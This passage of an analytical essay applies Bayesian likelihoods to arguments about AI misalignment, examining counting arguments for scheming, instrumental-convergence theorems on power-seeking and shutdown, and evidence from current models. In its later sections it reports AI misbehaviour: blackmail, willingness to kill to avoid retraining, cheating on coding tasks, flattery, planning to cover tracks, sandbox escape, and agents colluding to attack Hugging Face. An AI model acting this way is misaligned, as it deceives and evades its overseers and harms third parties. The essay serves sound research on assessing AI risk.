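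The collaboration made real progress by settling what to look for, but it didn't settle how much each failure should count against a theory. A likelihood would have settled that too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory's supporters give a prediction a probability of 0.9 and everyone else gives it 0.3. If the prediction fails, the odds on the theory fall by a factor of 7. If the supporters then say that the prediction was peripheral and had a probability of only 0.5, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.4. But if they wrote down 0.9 beforehand, they can't say this without contradicting themselves.

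### Which rules carry over to AI

Dienes's rule works best when an earlier study has measured the same quantity in the same units. Psychologists are better placed to meet this condition than people who argue about AI risk. Researchers can measure how often AI assistants cheat on programming tasks, but they have no earlier superhuman systems from which to estimate how often such systems turn against people. The rule can therefore constrain narrow predictions about present systems, but the step from the broad argument to each narrow prediction still needs a separate defence.

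Replication is also harder. Developers can run the same test on one model thousands of times and learn precisely how that model behaves, but those results don't show whether its successor will behave the same way, because they change the training between models. The closest thing to a replication is to take the scale from one generation and test the prediction on the next.

The hardest problem is hindsight, because translators of the misalignment argument already know much of the record. The experts in Amsterdam, by contrast, described typical effects in their fields, not the 1,710 results that Stefan and colleagues would recalculate. Old texts, such as Yudkowsky's 2021 remarks, help where they are specific. For everything else, a translator can keep the rules simple enough to leave little to adjust, and can give more weight to future observations.

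The first rule worth keeping is to fix the outcome space before anyone assigns a probability. Stefan and colleagues could compare their experts because all six had placed chips on the same grid. Optimists and pessimists could likewise compare their probabilities for the five outcomes, once they had agreed on definitions. If they can't agree on one list of outcomes, they can calculate the Bayes factor with each of two lists and check whether it changes direction.

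Each reading should also come with its auxiliary assumptions and the evidence for them. Van Lissa and colleagues usefully propose tracking changes to theories with version numbers, as programmers do with software. The first number goes up when a theory's new claims contradict an earlier version, and the last goes up when a change only clarifies. A pessimist who switched from predicting open hostility to predicting concealment would therefore have to publish version 2. The good conduct of assistants would still count against version 1, and only events after version 2's release could count in its favor. Van Lissa and colleagues think such updating would also weaken the incentive to be vague, because a theory that failed a test could be revised and stay in use.

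We should also use the same procedure to turn both sides' arguments into probabilities. The resulting predictions need not be equally sharp, since an argument that implies nothing about present assistants should give each of the five outcomes 20%. For an argument that does favour some outcomes, one crude procedure is to divide 70% evenly among those outcomes and 30% evenly among the rest.

Under alignment by default, we expect A or B, so they share 70% of the probability, 0.35 each, and the other three outcomes get 0.10 each. Under the open-hostility reading, we expect D or E, which leaves 0.10 for B. Under the concealment reading, we also expect A or B. If B happens, the Bayes factors for the misalignment argument are 0.29 for open hostility, 0.57 for the diffuse reading and 1 for concealment. Raising the 70% to 90% changes the first two to 0.07 and 0.44 and leaves the third at 1. The choice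 of percentage affects how much B counts against the misalignment argument, but not whether it does.

The remaining rule is to publish the result under several readings. Bayesian Spectacles' *The Misconception* does this for a single data set, comparing one sceptical hypothesis with three versions of the opposing view. The data favour the sceptical hypothesis over these versions by factors of 7.1, 5.0 and 26.2, so a reader can reject any one version without changing which side the data favour. Dividing one factor by another also compares the versions with each other. For example, dividing 26.2 by 5.0 shows that the most cautious version predicted the data about five times as well as the most optimistic.

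For AI, the report should give each side at least one reading it would accept as its own, and say who chose the others. Readers could then see which conclusions depend on fine judgements. In the original five-outcome table, B slightly favoured the concealment reading, which gave it a probability of 0.35, over alignment by default, which gave it 0.30. The crude procedure gives both 0.35, which removes the advantage. Anyone who still claims that B favours concealment needs a reason for the extra 0.05 that doesn't come from having seen B happen.

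## Whether the arguments' own content supplies a probability

The 70% in the crude procedure comes from the translator, not from either side's argument. Two arguments for expecting misalignment might seem to supply a probability themselves, because each makes a quantitative claim. According to the *counting argument*, more goals lead an AI system to scheme than to sincerely behave well. According to *instrumental convergence*, most goals would lead an agent to seek power. If someone could define "more" and "most" exactly, a probability might follow without further judgement.

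### More ways to scheme

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith sets out the counting argument in his report *Scheming AIs*. It concerns *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the usual way to train a neural network. SGD adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps that tend to improve its score.

Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is one bounded stretch of training. The AI might score well because it values those coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. Each of these is a fairly specific goal. A schemer scores well because it wants something beyond the episode and expects to get more of it by passing training first. Almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, would give it this reason to score well. There are therefore more high-scoring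 schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.

The strict counting argument concludes from this that SGD will probably select a schemer. The conclusion follows if SGD is equally likely to pick any individual model that scores well. With 999 high-scoring schemers for every high-scoring non-schemer, the probability of a schemer would then be 99.9%.

Carlsmith doubts that SGD works like this, and compares it to a man choosing a restaurant. Suppose the man's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and no others. If he picks a restaurant at random, the probability that he eats Mexican food is 1/11, or about 9%. But he may prefer one cuisine, and someone who doesn't know which would put the probability closer to 50%. Similarly, SGD may be more likely to produce one kind of model, regardless of how many models of each kind there are.

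Selection can also overcome a very lopsided count of goals. In another of Carlsmith's examples, there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for each non-scheming one, but each step of SGD can halve the remaining goals, so a hundred extra steps would be enough to find a non-schemer. A large training run may contain more than a million steps. These steps help only if a non-schemer scores better, and a schemer tries to score as well as a sincere system would. Carlsmith thinks a non-schemer might still have the advantage, because scheming takes extra computation.

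Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. It says that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to be a schemer and still score well, so scheming deserves "substantive weight" unless someone has a strong account of why training would avoid it. The number of goals still matters here, since Carlsmith would not give the same weight to the idea that a model games its training to get its developers a pay rise. He admits that the argument is "unprincipled and informal", and wonders whether scheming seems plausible to him partly because the people around him take it seriously.

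"Substantive weight" could mean 5% or 50%, and the odds at those two probabilities differ by a factor of 19. Only the strict version of the argument, not the hazy one, implies a definite number, and it needs an assumption that Carlsmith himself doubts. This matters a lot because Carlsmith writes in *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)* that a fairly large portion of the case for expecting schemers comes down to some version of the counting argument.

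### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* applies the same reasoning to whether trained networks overfit, a question whose answer we know. A network *overfits* if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Each network computes a function, which assigns an output to every possible input. Doing well on new examples requires a fairly specific function, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on inputs outside its training set. More functions overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning SGD should select one that overfits.

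One of their examples is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trains on only 992 pairs. There are 19,999^99,999,008 functions that give the correct sum for all 992, a number with about 430 million digits. The share of these functions that also solve at least half of the remaining pairs is too small for standard software to compute. Yet networks trained this way do learn to add. Larger networks also usually generalise better, whereas the count implies that they should generalise worse because they can compute more functions.

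Tom Goldstein and colleagues found that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. They rewarded networks for failing on new examples, and the resulting networks scored almost perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on others. The parameters of these networks were usually close to those that SGD finds in ordinary training, so SGD routinely finds good solutions even though bad ones lie nearby.

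### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. It works for dice because people make dice to land on each side equally often. Elsewhere, the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

A standard example is the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to one metre, and we want the probability that a cube's edge is shorter than half a metre. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability is 1/2. If all face areas are equally likely, it is 1/4, and if all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8. Someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer one of these answers.

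The philosopher Michael Huemer would keep the principle of indifference but apply it only to whatever explains everything else. This could protect the counting argument from the parody, because if an AI's goals explain its behaviour, we could be indifferent among goals without being indifferent among functions.

Belrose and Pope deny that goals explain behaviour in this way. They think training gives an AI many habits, which different situations trigger, and that a goal is only a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. They also think a separate slot that could hold any goal would be wasteful, because the network would have to learn many things its task doesn't require. Counting therefore can't settle whether to count goals or behaviours, because that depends on how AI systems work internally.

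### One neuron, counted six ways

The choice of what to count can matter even for a single artificial neuron with two input signals. The signal x₁ is +1 if a person is watching and −1 if not, and x₂ is +1 if the computer is keeping a log and −1 if not. The neuron cooperates if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, where b, w₁ and w₂ are its parameters. During training, at least one signal is always +1, and the neuron learns to cooperate in all three of these situations. We want to know whether it will also cooperate when nobody is watching and there is no log.

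Exactly two rules fit the training data: always cooperate, and cooperate only when observed. The table gives the probability of the first rule under six ways of counting.

| What we count | Further assumption | Probability that it always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Both rules equally likely | 50% |
| Parameter settings | Each parameter uniform between −1 and 1 | 57% |
| Parameter settings | Each parameter on the same bell curve around zero | 71% |
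| Programs | "Always cooperate" is shorter by three bits | 89% |
| Programs | "Always cooperate" is longer by three bits | 11% |
| Aims | 1,000 aims favour the second rule, one favours the first | 0.1% |

The neuron always cooperates if b is larger than |w₁| + |w₂|. It follows the second rule if all three parameters are positive and none is larger than the other two combined. With uniform parameters, the probabilities are 1/12 and 1/16, a ratio of 4 to 3. A bell curve changes the ratio because it puts more probability on different regions of the same space.

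Suppose every program is ten bits long and the computer ignores any bits after the first complete instruction. If one instruction takes two bits and another takes five, 2⁸ = 256 programs begin with the short one and 2⁵ = 32 begin with the long one. Which instruction is shorter depends on the programming language.

A real neuron of this kind has no aims, so the last row makes sense only for a far more capable system. The strict counting argument belongs in that row. Carlsmith notes that there seem to be infinitely many possible goals, so we need a *measure* (a rule that assigns a size to each set of goals) rather than a count.

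### Counting by simplicity

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the parody counts the wrong things. He argued that we should count algorithms and weight them by simplicity. Simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters. The rules of addition are much shorter than a list of 100 million sums, so this method correctly predicts that networks learn to add.

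Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, argued that simplicity doesn't favour good goals. He compared "The goal is helpfulness" with the shorter phrase "The goal is", followed by whatever happens to be in the computer's memory. The shorter phrase gives the AI a random goal, and almost all random goals are bad.

We can write this as a formula. Suppose it takes g bits to specify helpfulness, and m bits to specify whatever a schemer needs that a sincere system doesn't. If almost anything in the goal slot produces a schemer, the ratio of schemers to sincere systems is:

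2^(g − m)

Schemers are 1,024 times as common as sincere systems if g = 30 and m = 20, and 1,024 times rarer if the two numbers are swapped. Nobody has measured either number for a real AI. Byrnes in effect makes m small by assuming from the start that the AI is powerful enough to plan and deceive. He concedes that deception takes more computation, since a deceiver must track both the truth and its story. This would make schemers less likely if training favours fast algorithms as well as short ones.

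Another participant thought the choice of measure hardly matters, because most goals differ from human values under any reasonable one. If so, the result would not depend on the translator's judgement. Jefferys and Berger removed that dependence for Mercury's orbit by trying a whole family of distributions, but nobody in the discussion carried out a similar check for goals. A critic objected that the same reasoning would seem to rule out image classifiers and speech synthesis, which work.

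The critic also described an AI that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Developers fixed this by moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes. The example shows that a little well-chosen data can outweigh a huge number of possible rules, at least when the unwanted rule leads to a lower score in some of the training episodes. A schemer would try to avoid revealing itself through lower scores.

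### Whether a hefty prior was a mistake

The hazy argument can also be parodied by arguing that overfitting deserves substantive weight because there are lots of ways for a network to overfit and still score well in training. Belrose and Pope think this parody fails as badly as the strict version, since we now have a great deal of evidence that networks generalise.

Carlsmith answered that it was reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability before that evidence came in. He is right that a false prediction doesn't show that the probability behind it was foolish. If one person gave overfitting a 50% chance and another was certain it wouldn't happen, seeing the network generalise favours the second person by only a factor of 2. The strict argument implied that generalisation had almost no chance, so the same observation all but rules it out. The parody therefore refutes the claim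 that SGD picks functions at random, but counts much less against the hazy argument.

This defence also limits the hazy argument. If the argument only supplies a starting probability, evidence about which solutions SGD tends to find should soon replace that probability. The success of ordinary networks is such evidence, but it bears only indirectly on scheming, because an overfitted network fails tests on new examples and a successful schemer passes them. Learning that SGD avoids solutions that fail these tests doesn't tell us much about which of two passing solutions it will find.

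Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of schemers arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. This number doesn't follow from rejecting the principle of indifference, because that only removes a reason to think scheming is likely. They also argue briefly that scheming is hard for networks to learn. For example, networks tend towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it sees a subtle sign that it could escape. This is a reason to lower the probability, but someone who starts at 20% would need a Bayes factor of about 250 to get to 0.1%, and Belrose and Pope don't calculate one.

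### Power and rearranged rewards

Instrumental convergence concerns what an AI would do to achieve its goals, whatever they are. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI systems to drivers, who are going to different places but almost all need to stop for fuel. In his version of the argument, Nick Bostrom lists self-preservation, resources and better technology among the things that help achieve a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

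Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to inferring that an agent is likely to pursue something because it would help the agent achieve its goals. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his own goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and might not work. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that arguments of this kind need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

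Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the claim a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Their agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. To compare two options across "most" goals, they take any assignment of rewards to states and rearrange it in every possible way. One option is better for most goals if it is better under at least as many of these rearrangements as the other is.

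Suppose a patient agent can settle in state X, state Y or a shutdown state, and the rewards for these states are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are six possible orders, and shutdown has the highest reward in two of them. The agent therefore avoids shutdown in the other four, or two thirds of the orders.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) shows how easy it is to reverse this result, though he offers no new theorem. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a group of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and there are two outside it, the highest reward lies in Dreamland under 10/12 (83%) of the arrangements of rewards.

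If the agent really would go to Dreamland, then developers can easily make it harmless. Thorstad is more sympathetic to the answer that a clever agent would notice that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. But if the number of states makes no difference there, it also shouldn't matter that shutdown is only one state. The misalignment table had the same problem, since a uniform reading gave B a different probability when the outcomes were split or merged.

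Thorstad also doubts that rearrangements can predict what a real agent will do. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. A rearranged Thorstad could prefer to rob her, and if we add blackmail and murder to the options, most rearrangements will favour a crime. This doesn't make the real Thorstad any more likely to commit one. The number of rearrangements that favour crime would matter only if his upbringing could easily have given him those values.

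Turner's theorem therefore supports a claim about the share of rearrangements, but it doesn't give a probability that a trained AI will seek power. Thorstad adds that an argument for catastrophe must establish more than that an AI would want power, since most people want to be paid but few would rob a bank. He doesn't give a probability of catastrophic power-seeking either. He believes that a superintelligent AI would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That is also a claim about what training produces, so it needs evidence, as the pessimists' claim does.

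### An agent with randomly chosen desires

Gallow assigns probabilities to goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires give a score to every *world*, or complete way that things might turn out. He calls her desires randomly sampled if we expect the same score for every world, our uncertainty about each score is symmetrical around that value, and the scores are probabilistically independent of one another. Sia chooses the option with the highest expected score.

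In a one-off decision between any two options, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is gathering resources and the other is dancing the Macarena. If there are at least three options and the scores of possible worlds all follow the same bell curve, Sia is more likely to prefer options with more predictable results, because the expected score of an option that could lead to many different worlds averages good and bad ones. In one example with three options, the probabilities of being preferred are 38%, 33% and 29%. With four options, none can have a probability below 12.5%.

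The effects can be larger when one decision leads to others. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four later prizes, and each of the five is equally likely to be her favourite. She waits unless today's is her favourite, which gives a probability of 80%. Gallow also finds that she is more likely than not to preserve her desires in many simple decisions. Suppose she can keep them and choose between a and b, or change them and certainly end up with a. If each of the three possible results is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires with a probability of two thirds. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this part of the thesis, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

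Gallow distinguishes a preference for future choices from a preference for survival or power. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, after which, if she survives, she gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so with randomly sampled desires she will probably play. He concludes that we should assign a probability of at most 50% to Sia promoting her survival, improving her own mind or acquiring resources. He also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion may be more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will pick either.

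The even odds between two options are compatible with a strong tendency to seek resources. Suppose Sia has ten complete plans, each equally likely to be the best, and nine of them begin with gathering resources. Any two plans have even odds against each other, but the probability that Sia will begin by gathering resources is 90%. But if we divide the tenth plan into 91 slightly different versions and treat all 100 plans as equally likely, that probability falls to 9%.

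When a critic raised a decision of this sort, Gallow replied that there are more plans that keep choices open, but that these plans also leave more to chance. He had no idea which effect would be larger. He then asked people who reject his way of spreading probability over Sia's desires which distribution they would use instead. That is a fair question for anyone who wants a number from the thesis, including Gallow.

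### Power that nobody can rank

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) requires a claim about "most goals" to hold under every probability distribution that meets three conditions. His agent gives every final outcome a value from 0 to 1. The distribution over these values must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no pattern of values, and give zero probability to an agent that values every outcome equally. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the values are independent.

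He defines power through *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. Suppose one position lets an agent bring about every lottery that a second position does, and some others too. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the first position. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Survival roughly fits this definition, since an agent that survives can still do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it.

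Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney therefore also considers definitions of power that ignore which outcomes an agent can bring about. These definitions rank more positions, but he proves that no ranking can cover every pair of positions and still predict which of the two an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose.

His proof uses two positions, shown here with ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can eliminate one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the other nine at 1/12. An agent that is easy to please values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1. It expects a value of 1 in the first position and 0.92 in the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It expects 0.11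 in the first position and 0.25 in the second, so it prefers the second.

If 30% of agents are hard to please and the rest are easy, the second position has a probability of 30%. Tarsney's conditions allow distributions arbitrarily close to that mixture or to any other. We can't say which position gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, until we know something about the agent's goals.

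Tarsney thinks the thesis is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better than that, so many agents would take risks to reach it. He leaves the probabilities to future research because they require a specific distribution over goals.

Under the simplest distribution of values, a uniform one from 0 to 1, just over half of agents would try to gain absolute power even with a 1% chance of success, which is a strange result. Suppose there are many outcomes with independently drawn values, so the agent's favourite is worth almost 1. An attempt succeeds with probability p and gives the agent that outcome. If the attempt fails, the agent gets an outcome with value f, and if it never tries, it gets one with value s. It tries if p + (1 − p)f is greater than s, which has a probability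 of (1 + p)/2. With a 30% chance of success, 65% of agents would try.

The share of agents that try at p = 0.3 is as high as 65% because, on these assumptions, failure is no worse on average than the status quo. If failure always has a value of 0, the share falls to 30%. If every agent also values the status quo at 0.9 or more, none try. Both changes add assumptions about agents' goals, which the formal argument was meant to avoid.

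Gallow and Tarsney also use different outcome spaces. Gallow's worlds include the agent's own choice, because an AI that loves calculating digits of pi might not want to stop in order to disempower humanity. Described this way, two positions never share an outcome, so neither can offer everything the other does. Tarsney's final outcomes can be the same whichever route the agent takes. He recognises that an agent might dislike the act of seeking power, but suggests that it is just as likely to enjoy it if we know nothing about its preferences.

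### What formalisation leaves to choose

The formal work rules out some readings of the arguments. The overfitting example makes it unreasonable to claim that SGD chooses at random among all functions that fit its training data. Gallow and Thorstad show that agents needn't pursue something merely because it would be useful. Tarsney shows, without relying on one particular distribution, that agents with random goals prefer a position that offers strictly more than another. But without a distribution, we usually can't tell how strong that preference is, and Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

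Suppose training gives an AI the intended goals with probability t and random goals otherwise, and that only an AI with random goals might try to gain absolute power. If it would try with probability 65%, as in the example, the overall probability of an attempt is 0.65(1 − t). This is 6.5% if t is 0.9 and 58.5% if t is 0.1. The theorems about instrumental convergence can help estimate the 65%, but optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about t. The counting argument is an attempt to estimate t, and its result depends on the measure over goals or programs.

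Even with an agreed measure, neither argument gives a probability for outcome B in the five-outcome example without further assumptions about what an AI can do now and what it expects to gain.

If we want a measure to describe what training does, however, we can estimate it by experiment instead of choosing it by taste. We could train the neuron ten thousand times from random starting points and count how often it cooperates when nobody is watching. We would then not need any of the table's six rows. Researchers can do the same with small networks, but companies train their largest systems only a few times, and a successful schemer would pass the same tests as a sincere system. For those systems, we have to base the measure on the behaviour of existing AI and an assumption about how much of that behaviour will carry over to more capable successors.

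## What the arguments imply about present AI systems

Both sides accept that existing AI models usually help people and sometimes behave badly. They disagree about how a misaligned model of today's ability would behave, and neither side can answer that question from its argument without an additional assumption.

### One record, three explanations

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists six kinds of misbehaviour. In tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and left itself secret notes. In a fictional scenario written at Anthropic, nine out of ten models from various companies seemed willing to kill a person rather than accept an update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks, and xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". An update made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, and several chatbots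 encouraged users' delusions.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that if AIs have alien drives, we should expect this record. They have to assume that the drives already show in unusual situations, even though companies train their models hard to appear normal. They compare this with human evolution. Our ancestors' desires led them to have children, but birth rates collapsed once people had contraception. If AI drives work similarly, we should expect models that help in typical conversations and do strange things elsewhere. Without the assumption that the drives already show this way, alien drives could also produce models that seem normal until they are far more capable, or models so erratic that nobody could sell them.

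Barnett and colleagues attribute the same six items to human drives. They assume that a model trained on human writing will act as people would in its position. Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, gave this assumption some support in a December 2025 talk. He argued that models learn human concepts of good and bad from text, so those concepts are available to shape their motives, whereas the creatures evolution shaped had no concept of genetic fitness that could become a motive. Carlsmith still found it plausible that AI motives would be alien, partly because models think so differently from us. He showed the reasoning of an OpenAI model that kept repeating the phrase "they parted illusions" while considering whether to cheat.

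Barnett and colleagues argue that AI systems, like people, rarely behave badly. That may be true in ordinary conversations, but nine out of ten models seemed willing to kill in the fictional scenario, and few employees would kill someone to avoid retraining. Researchers could give people the same written scenarios and compare how often people and models choose each option.

Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept human-like answers as proof of human drives. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, another page of the supplement, they argue that a language model switches easily between personas. They care about the machinery that picks the persona.

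Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* gave a more favourable account in November 2025. In one of his examples, a language model was tested as a stock trader. A colleague gave it inside information while warning it about insider trading, others said they were counting on it, and it made the illegal trade. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model inferred that its bosses wanted the trade but preferred not to say so. In effect, he assumes that models misbehave mainly when they misjudge what people want. He cites a result in which prompts that strongly discouraged or encouraged the behaviour moved its rate to nearly 0% or nearly 100%.

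A critic of the essay responded with a figure from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5. The model cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks, even when the prompt asked it to say if a task was infeasible. Another critic complained that models invent quotations and then invent sources for them. Someone replied that this was hallucination, a failure of reliability, but the critic thought the quotations suited his request too well to be random errors. People who disagree about whether inventing quotations counts as lying will record different data from the same conversation.

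The record, as the table summarises it, is that models usually help but sometimes do harmful or strange things in tests and unusual conversations. The table gives invented probabilities of that record under each explanation, with and without the assumption.

| Explanation | Connecting assumption | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien drives | The drives already show, but only in unusual situations | 0.60 | 0.15 |
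| Human drives | A model acts as an ordinary person would in its position | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Intended goals | A model misbehaves mainly when it misjudges what people want | 0.50 | 0.10 |

With Yudkowsky and Soares's assumption but not Garriga-Alonso's, the record favours alien drives over intended goals by a factor of 6. With Garriga-Alonso's but not theirs, it favours intended goals by a factor of 3.3. With both, it favours alien drives by a factor of only 1.2, which means little when the numbers are this rough. Similarly, the record favours human drives over alien drives by a factor of 2 if only Barnett and colleagues' assumption is included, but favours alien drives by a factor of 2 if both sides' assumptions are. The comparison is fair only if it includes every explanation's assumption, and each side then needs to give independent evidence for its own.

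Alien drives alone would also not be enough to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith compares AI systems to image classifiers, which can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus, although no person would. Such a classifier works differently from human vision but may still do well on ordinary photographs. Similarly, an AI with alien drives leads to catastrophe only if it behaves strangely on the inputs that matter, and does so by seeking power. If each of these steps had a probability of 0.3, alien drives would lead to catastrophe 9% of the time.

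Barnett and colleagues make a related objection to evidence from *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model break its rules. They see no reason to expect anyone to choose a superintelligent AI's inputs in order to confuse it. This is a good reply to the evidence from jailbreaks, but it doesn't apply to the cases where chatbots encouraged users' delusions, since most of those users weren't trying to make the model misbehave.

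### Thoughts of takeover

Garriga-Alonso also relies on the observation that nobody had seen a model scheme to take over the world. He considers the objection that models aren't yet clever enough to take over, and answers that they also aren't clever enough to hide such plans in their *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. So he assumes that a misaligned model would already be thinking about takeover, and that researchers could read those thoughts.

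If misaligned models of today's ability think about takeover, and researchers would have found such thoughts by now with probability 0.9, then finding none favours alignment by a factor of 10. If misaligned models of this ability don't think about takeover, finding none favours neither side. Someone who considers these two possibilities equally likely gets a factor of about 1.8 in favour of alignment.

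One critic doubted that a misaligned model would think about takeover so early, comparing it to a chess program that starts steering towards good endgames only once it can distinguish them from bad ones. Another critic thought the argument proved too much, because it would rule out every clever behaviour that models don't yet show.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, came across the answers to a test it was taking. Anthropic was trying out a tool that translates a network's internal activity into words, and the output showed the model considering how to cover its tracks. If models can plan concealment internally, a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence than Garriga-Alonso assumes. But in another case, Mythos broke out onto the internet and posted details of its escape on public websites, which a careful schemer would not do.

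### Friendliness that companies train for

Yudkowsky and Soares discount most good conduct by AI systems as evidence because companies train for it. They point out that a language model trained to play a grizzled sea captain doesn't become one, and they think the same of a model trained to play a kind assistant. The critics' comparison with a coworker's homemade cookies leaves out this training. The cookies would reveal less about the coworker's generosity if an employer had adjusted thousands of features of the coworker's brain until the coworker baked them.

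Suppose that without training in manners, a benevolent model would be friendly in 90% of conversations and a strange one in 45%. One friendly conversation would then favour benevolence by a factor of 2. If training in manners raises these rates to 99% and 95%, the factor falls to 1.04. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that training can make friendliness nearly useless as evidence.

Their point is about the likelihood, but training could also change the prior. Barnett and colleagues believe that people mostly get what they train for, in which case training models to act friendly also makes benevolent models more common. If it raised the share of benevolent models from 20% to 70%, an observer who learned about the training should become much more optimistic, even before talking to a model. The sea captain example doesn't show whether this happens, because playing a role for one conversation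 is different from undergoing months of training. Researchers could investigate this by training models to be friendly in some kinds of situation and measuring how they behave in very different ones.

### How many successes offset a failure

Good and bad conduct can differ greatly in how much they reveal. Suppose a misaligned model behaves well in a given conversation with probability 0.95 and an aligned model does so with probability 0.99. A good conversation changes the odds of misalignment by a factor of 0.95/0.99, or 0.96. A bad one changes them by 0.05/0.01, or 5. The number n of independent good conversations that offset one bad one satisfies:

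0.96ⁿ × 5 = 1

The unrounded ratio gives an n of about 39. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time need not be 95% nice. The example is consistent with this, since its misaligned model behaves well 95% of the time.

Carlsmith complains that some people learn from alignment failures but not from successes. Many became more worried in 2023 when Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, threatened its users. Carlsmith thinks they should have become less worried when later assistants didn't threaten users, and that refusing to update in this direction probably violates Bayesianism.

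Pessimists must count both good and bad conduct as evidence, but the two need not change their estimates equally. Someone who starts at even odds should lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to 49% after a good conversation, and raise it to 83% after a bad one. Before the conversation, that person gives good conduct a probability of 97%, so the likely small decrease balances the unlikely large increase. A pessimist can therefore barely react to one pleasant conversation and still follow the rules of probability, but it breaks those rules to react strongly to a single failure and not at all to hundreds of independent successes.

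With these numbers, the evidence favours misalignment if more than about one conversation in 40 goes badly. Yudkowsky and Soares's list of six kinds of misbehaviour can't be used this way, because they don't report how many observations they searched. If each kind counts as one failure and the observations are independent, six failures among 60 observations favour misalignment by about 1,700 to 1, six among 240 favour neither side, and six among 400 favour alignment by about 730 to 1. The failures found also depend on where people look. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Claude appears so often on their list because only Anthropic was setting up the relevant laboratory tests.

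Odds like 1,700 to 1 are far too extreme, because the observations are not independent. Every conversation with one model depends on the same parameters. Suppose 95% of the time misaligned training produces a model that always behaves well in ordinary conversation, and 5% of the time it produces one that never does. For aligned training, the figures are 99% and 1%. One good conversation still multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.96, but a million good conversations with the same model give the same total factor, because after the first we know which kind of model it is.

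Different models are related too. A company reuses its data and methods, and other companies copy them. Survey statisticians have a rough formula for such cases. If n observations have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, 39 good conversations count as about two independent ones, far too few to offset one failure. This gives pessimists a partial answer to Carlsmith, but they have to apply the same discount to failures. Claude models appear in three of the six items on the list, so those three are not independent findings about AI. The discount also weakens Carlsmith's example less than most, because later assistants came from new training runs. Their good behavior is therefore closer to independent evidence than another thousand conversations with one model would be.

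### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped the isolated computers they were running on and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

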